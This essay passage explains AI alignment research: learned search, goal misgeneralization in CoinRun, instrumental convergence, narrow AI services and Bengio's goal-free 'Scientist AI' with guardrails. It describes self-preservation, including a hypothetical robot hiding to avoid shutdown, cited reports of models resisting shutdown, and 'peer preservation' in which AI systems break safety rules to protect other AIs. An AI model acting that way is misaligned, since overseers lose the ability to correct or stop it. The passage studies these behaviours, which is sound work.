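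Hubinger and colleagues' main illustration is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on more of their genes, but people do not usually care how common their genes are. Someone who plans very well for her own goals may decide not to have children. They offer this only as an analogy and don't expect it to survive close scrutiny.

Their invented maze example shows the problem more exactly. A programmer rewards an agent for reaching doors, and every door in training happens to be red. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things get the same reward every time, so the reward does not favour either target. The two agents behave differently only when placed in a maze with blue doors and other red objects. Which target an agent has learned depends on something besides the reward, such as which one was easier to learn.

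This can happen whether or not the agent searches. But an agent that searches can find new ways of reaching the wrong target, so it matters when training is likely to produce one. Hubinger and colleagues give a simple model, in which the optimisation available in each kind of situation is

(P − f(x)) / N + x

Here P is the number of bits of optimisation that training can apply, and N is the number of kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. The trained system adds x bits by searching when it acts, and f(x) is the number of bits of training needed to produce a system that can do this. Suppose each bit of search takes 50 bits of training. With 20 kinds of situation, using those 50 bits to tune the policy instead would add 2.5 bits in each, so tuning is better. With 200 kinds, tuning would add only 0.25 bits in each, so search is better.

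The model is crude, as the paper acknowledges, but it suggests how design choices affect whether a system learns to search. Narrower tasks should make learned search less likely. The paper also conjectures that penalising slow computation would discourage search, while penalising long descriptions would encourage it, because a search procedure can compactly replace a long list of rules. A table that learns the output for each input separately will never contain a search.

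### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration that a system can learn a target other than the one it was rewarded for is several years old and used small networks. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. It trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, and the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

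The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and used that skill to run to the end of the level.

To find out what the agent's target was, the researchers made the end wall passable. An agent whose target was the wall should have stopped there, but this one kept running through it all 114 times it got that far. "Move right" therefore describes its target better than "reach the wall" or "get the coin".

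The training method also produced a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the training of the *actor*, the part that picks the moves. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The critic is the nearest thing in this agent to a desire because it ranks situations, but the actor ran past the situations it ranked highest. Once training is over, the actor works alone, so a designer could change all the critic's values, or delete the critic, and the agent would still run to the right. Removing the part most like a desire would therefore not remove the optimisation.

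Langosco and colleagues used Orseau and colleagues' method for comparing agents with devices to address whether the agent was really pursuing anything. They constructed paths on a grid to imitate different kinds of failure. A path that went efficiently to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of belonging to an agent, while one that wandered at random after an unfamiliar start had a probability of about 0.07. By this standard, going reliably to the wrong place is still goal-directed. This result doesn't show that the CoinRun agent searched internally, and Langosco and colleagues did not claim that it did.

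Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested a possible remedy. Their method looked at 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward there, and produced two candidates for what the original reward had been for: reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. They trained one agent to pursue the average of the two. For another, they assumed that a person had compared two images and picked the coin. They tested every agent on 50,000 levels:

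| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, sometimes jumping, with no training | 55.5% |
| Trained in the usual way | 59.1% |
| Retrained for both candidate targets | 65.4% |
| Retrained for the coin alone | 71.7% |

The ordinary agent's score of 59.1% is unimpressive compared with that of the untrained agent, which gets most of the coins just by bumping into them. A designer who didn't make this comparison might think the ordinary agent was pursuing coins with moderate success. The remedy helped but required further training, and outsiders can't easily check how it works because the method belongs to the researchers' own company.

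An easier remedy is to vary the training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

These remedies work if the designer already knows which two targets training has failed to separate. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they offered it a red line and a yellow gem instead, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training reward had not distinguished colour from shape, and few designers would have thought to check whether it did.

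Listing the possible targets of a language model is harder still. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Schlatter and colleagues on models that resist shutdown while an objective is incomplete. *AI Safety* (2026) describes "peer preservation", in which AI systems break safety rules to protect other AI systems. It suggests that the models may be imitating human drives from their training text, since this behaviour doesn't seem to serve the user's goal. That is plausible, but rewards for finishing tasks might also explain some resistance to shutdown. Nobody has yet found a test for these models as clear as moving the coin.

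### Means that serve almost any goal

A planner can have a reason to avoid shutdown even if nothing in its training rewarded survival. Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* is that certain means are useful for such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes staying in existence, keeping one's final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

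Suppose the calculating robot's utility function counts how many times it cleans the kitchen over the next 100 evenings. Its world model includes a 50% chance that its owner will switch it off for good tonight before it starts. If it goes to the kitchen as usual, the expected total is 50. If it hides in the cellar tonight and she then forgets about switching it off, the expected total is 99. It therefore hides, although no part of it assigns any value to being switched on. The same calculation would lead it to hide if it were counting clean halls or paperclips.

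The word "drive" obscures why the robot hides. Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone counteracts them. Bostrom found the term short and evocative but objected that it suggests an inner urge that willpower can sometimes resist. People file tax returns to avoid getting into trouble, and nobody would say they have a drive to file them. The robot hides for a similar reason. To stop it hiding, a designer would have to change its goal, options or information, because it has no survival instinct to remove.

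Changing the goal can work. If the utility function counted only tonight's cleaning, going to the kitchen would be worth 0.5 and hiding 0, so the robot would go to the kitchen.

Limiting how much the machine is supposed to achieve works less well. Bostrom considers an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep using resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check would add less expected utility than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as no other action had a higher expected utility.

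Bostrom also lists exceptions. A software agent that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy. An agent with poor technology, or with rivals as powerful as itself, may lose more than it gains by acquiring more resources. The thesis predicts which means an agent will value, but not what it will do to get them.

### Systems that don't plan

The robot will hide only if its goal depends on later evenings, its world model includes the off switch, and hiding is among the actions it compares. A heating controller doesn't meet most of these conditions. Tomorrow's temperature depends on whether the controller stays on, but the controller has no information about its power supply and can act only on the heater, so it can't try to prevent someone from unplugging it.

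A lookup table doesn't compare anything either, but this is less reassuring, because its makers may have copied a planner's choices into it. If they did, the row for "owner approaching the switch" will list hiding as the action, even if the planner that worked out the reason no longer exists.

Selection can produce the same behaviour without any planning. Animals that fled from predators left more descendants, even if they could not predict what would happen if they stayed. Similarly, if a shutdown always ended a robot's chance of reward during training, policies that happened to avoid the off switch would score better and training would strengthen them. Imitation could also produce this behaviour. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) warns that a system trained on human text might acquire human self-preservation along with other human habits.

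The usual argument for instrumental convergence fails for systems that don't plan, though they may still protect themselves for other reasons. The argument does apply to the system Bostrom imagined, because he defines intelligence partly as skill at planning. A system that works out which actions lead to its goal can also work out that being switched off does not, whether or not anything inside it resembles a belief or a desire.

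### Many narrow services

Some researchers therefore hope to get the benefits of very capable AI without building a system that has goals of its own. In 2019, for example, Eric Drexler proposed building many separate AI services, each for a limited task, that together could do everything a single general system could.

Hubinger and colleagues saw dividing work among specialised services as a possible way to make learned search less likely while remaining competitive, because each service would face fewer kinds of situation. A service can also search without much danger if its world model is narrow. A route planner compares thousands of routes, but it has information only about roads and traffic, not about the people who might switch it off, so the argument for self-preservation doesn't apply to it.

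The difficulty comes when people connect the services. Suppose one service suggests plans, another predicts their results, and a third carries out the plan with the best predicted results. None of them is an agent with a goal in the world, but together they have all the parts of the calculating robot. The proposal is safer only if someone monitors the combined system, which may be easier than monitoring a single network because the services exchange messages that people can read.

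Developers have mostly gone in the other direction. Bengio and colleagues observed in 2025 that the leading companies were trying to build general agents that could act on their own across almost all human tasks, and argued that competition between companies and countries favours such systems. To meet Hubinger and colleagues' condition of remaining competitive, a collection of narrow services would have to do the same work about as cheaply, which now looks hard.

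### A predictor with no goal

A group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed building a general AI system without a goal. Their "Scientist AI" would have a world model that generates theories to explain data, and a separate part that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. People could use it to speed up scientific research, to check the actions that other AI systems propose, and to study how to build more intelligent systems safely.

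The Scientist AI would be nearly the opposite of Bostrom's alien system, which has a goal but no clear analogue of belief. The Scientist AI would have very good analogues of beliefs, which change with evidence and can serve any purpose, but it would have no target in the world beyond its own accuracy.

The 2026 paper describes the predictor in more detail. An ordinary language model learns to continue text, so it learns what people would say, including what they say to deceive. Bengio and colleagues would first convert each text into a record that somebody said it. If a Flat Earth Society page states that the earth is accelerating upwards, the training data would record only that the page states this. The predictor would have to treat the claim itself as a separate statement and estimate its probability from how well it fits with everything else. Someone who asks about the earth should then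 get this estimate rather than an imitation of the page.

The training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that developers never reward or select a version of the predictor because of what happened, or would happen, after people used its answers. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data. It can predict the effects of its own answers, but training never favours an answer because of those effects. This removes the most obvious way a predictor might learn to make the world easier to predict.

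It might still acquire a goal by accident. Bengio and colleagues reply that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way over many questions, and that such patterns are rare among all the predictors with a given level of error. They prove that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of error before training, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. If one in a million were dangerous and training multiplied the share by at most 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000.

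The proof is short once one accepts that C and R are small, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether they are. The paper gives reasons to expect small values but doesn't measure them. Evolution is a reason for caution, since brains that plan are also a tiny share of all possible arrangements of cells, and selection found them because planning was useful. Bengio and colleagues can answer that planning to cause harm doesn't help a system predict a fixed set of data, but the ability to plan may help. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that predicting people might require a process similar to human judgement, and that a system able to reason about how others optimise could reuse the same machinery to optimise.

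The paper specifies what the conversion of texts must achieve but gives no finished method for it. It also rules out starting from an existing language model, so developers could not simply adapt the models they have. Bengio and colleagues still think experiments with adapted models could provide useful evidence.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

The most obvious objection is that a short program could turn a good predictor into an agent. Armstrong's argument from oracles used this step, connecting a machine that answers questions to one that acts on the answers. Bengio and colleagues conceded in 2025 that someone could ask the Scientist AI how to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. They called this a form of misuse and said that preventing it would require technical safeguards, security around the system, and laws.

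Their 2026 reply is more ambitious. If people want an agent, they can build one by writing ordinary code around the predictor and putting the agent's goals and rules in that code, where others can read and audit them. Before the system acts or releases an answer, the predictor estimates how much doing so would increase the risk of a harm the designers have specified, compared with doing nothing. If the increase is too large, the code blocks the action or answer.

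The measure is the change in the log-odds of harm, where the odds are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. If the limit is 1, the code withholds an answer that raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1%, because that raises the log-odds by about 2.3. It releases an answer that raises the probability to only 0.15%, because that adds about 0.4.

This reply has the advantage of moving the target from inside a trained network, where it is hardest to inspect, to a separate part that a designer can read and replace. An unwanted goal in the code would be much easier to find than the CoinRun agent's tendency to run to the right.

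An agent built around a disinterested predictor isn't necessarily safe. The agent's code may search for the plan that best achieves its goal, and the reasons for avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources would then apply to the whole system. The guardrail would have to recognise each harmful plan. Limiting the effect of each answer also doesn't limit their total effect. If 100 answers each added 0.05 to the log-odds of an outcome and the effects accumulated, the total increase would be 5, enough to turn odds of 1 to 1,000 into about 1 to 7. Bengio and colleagues have to assume separately that the total stays acceptable, and their proof doesn't cover the safety of agents built around the predictor.

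Designers must also say what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues admit that a definition that could withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the problem of aligning AI with human interests. They think an imperfect definition is good enough because training never optimises the predictor against it. That is a fair answer for the predictor, but a planner built around it would search for plans that count as harmless under the definition, and some might do so only because the definition missed something.

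*AI Safety* treats the Scientist AI as one component among several. If an agent proposed installing a software patch, for example, the predictor could forecast the likely consequences, but the surrounding system would still need independent verification and controls on what the agent can do. These measures would not stop someone with a copy of the predictor from writing the few lines of code that turn it into an agent with no guardrail.
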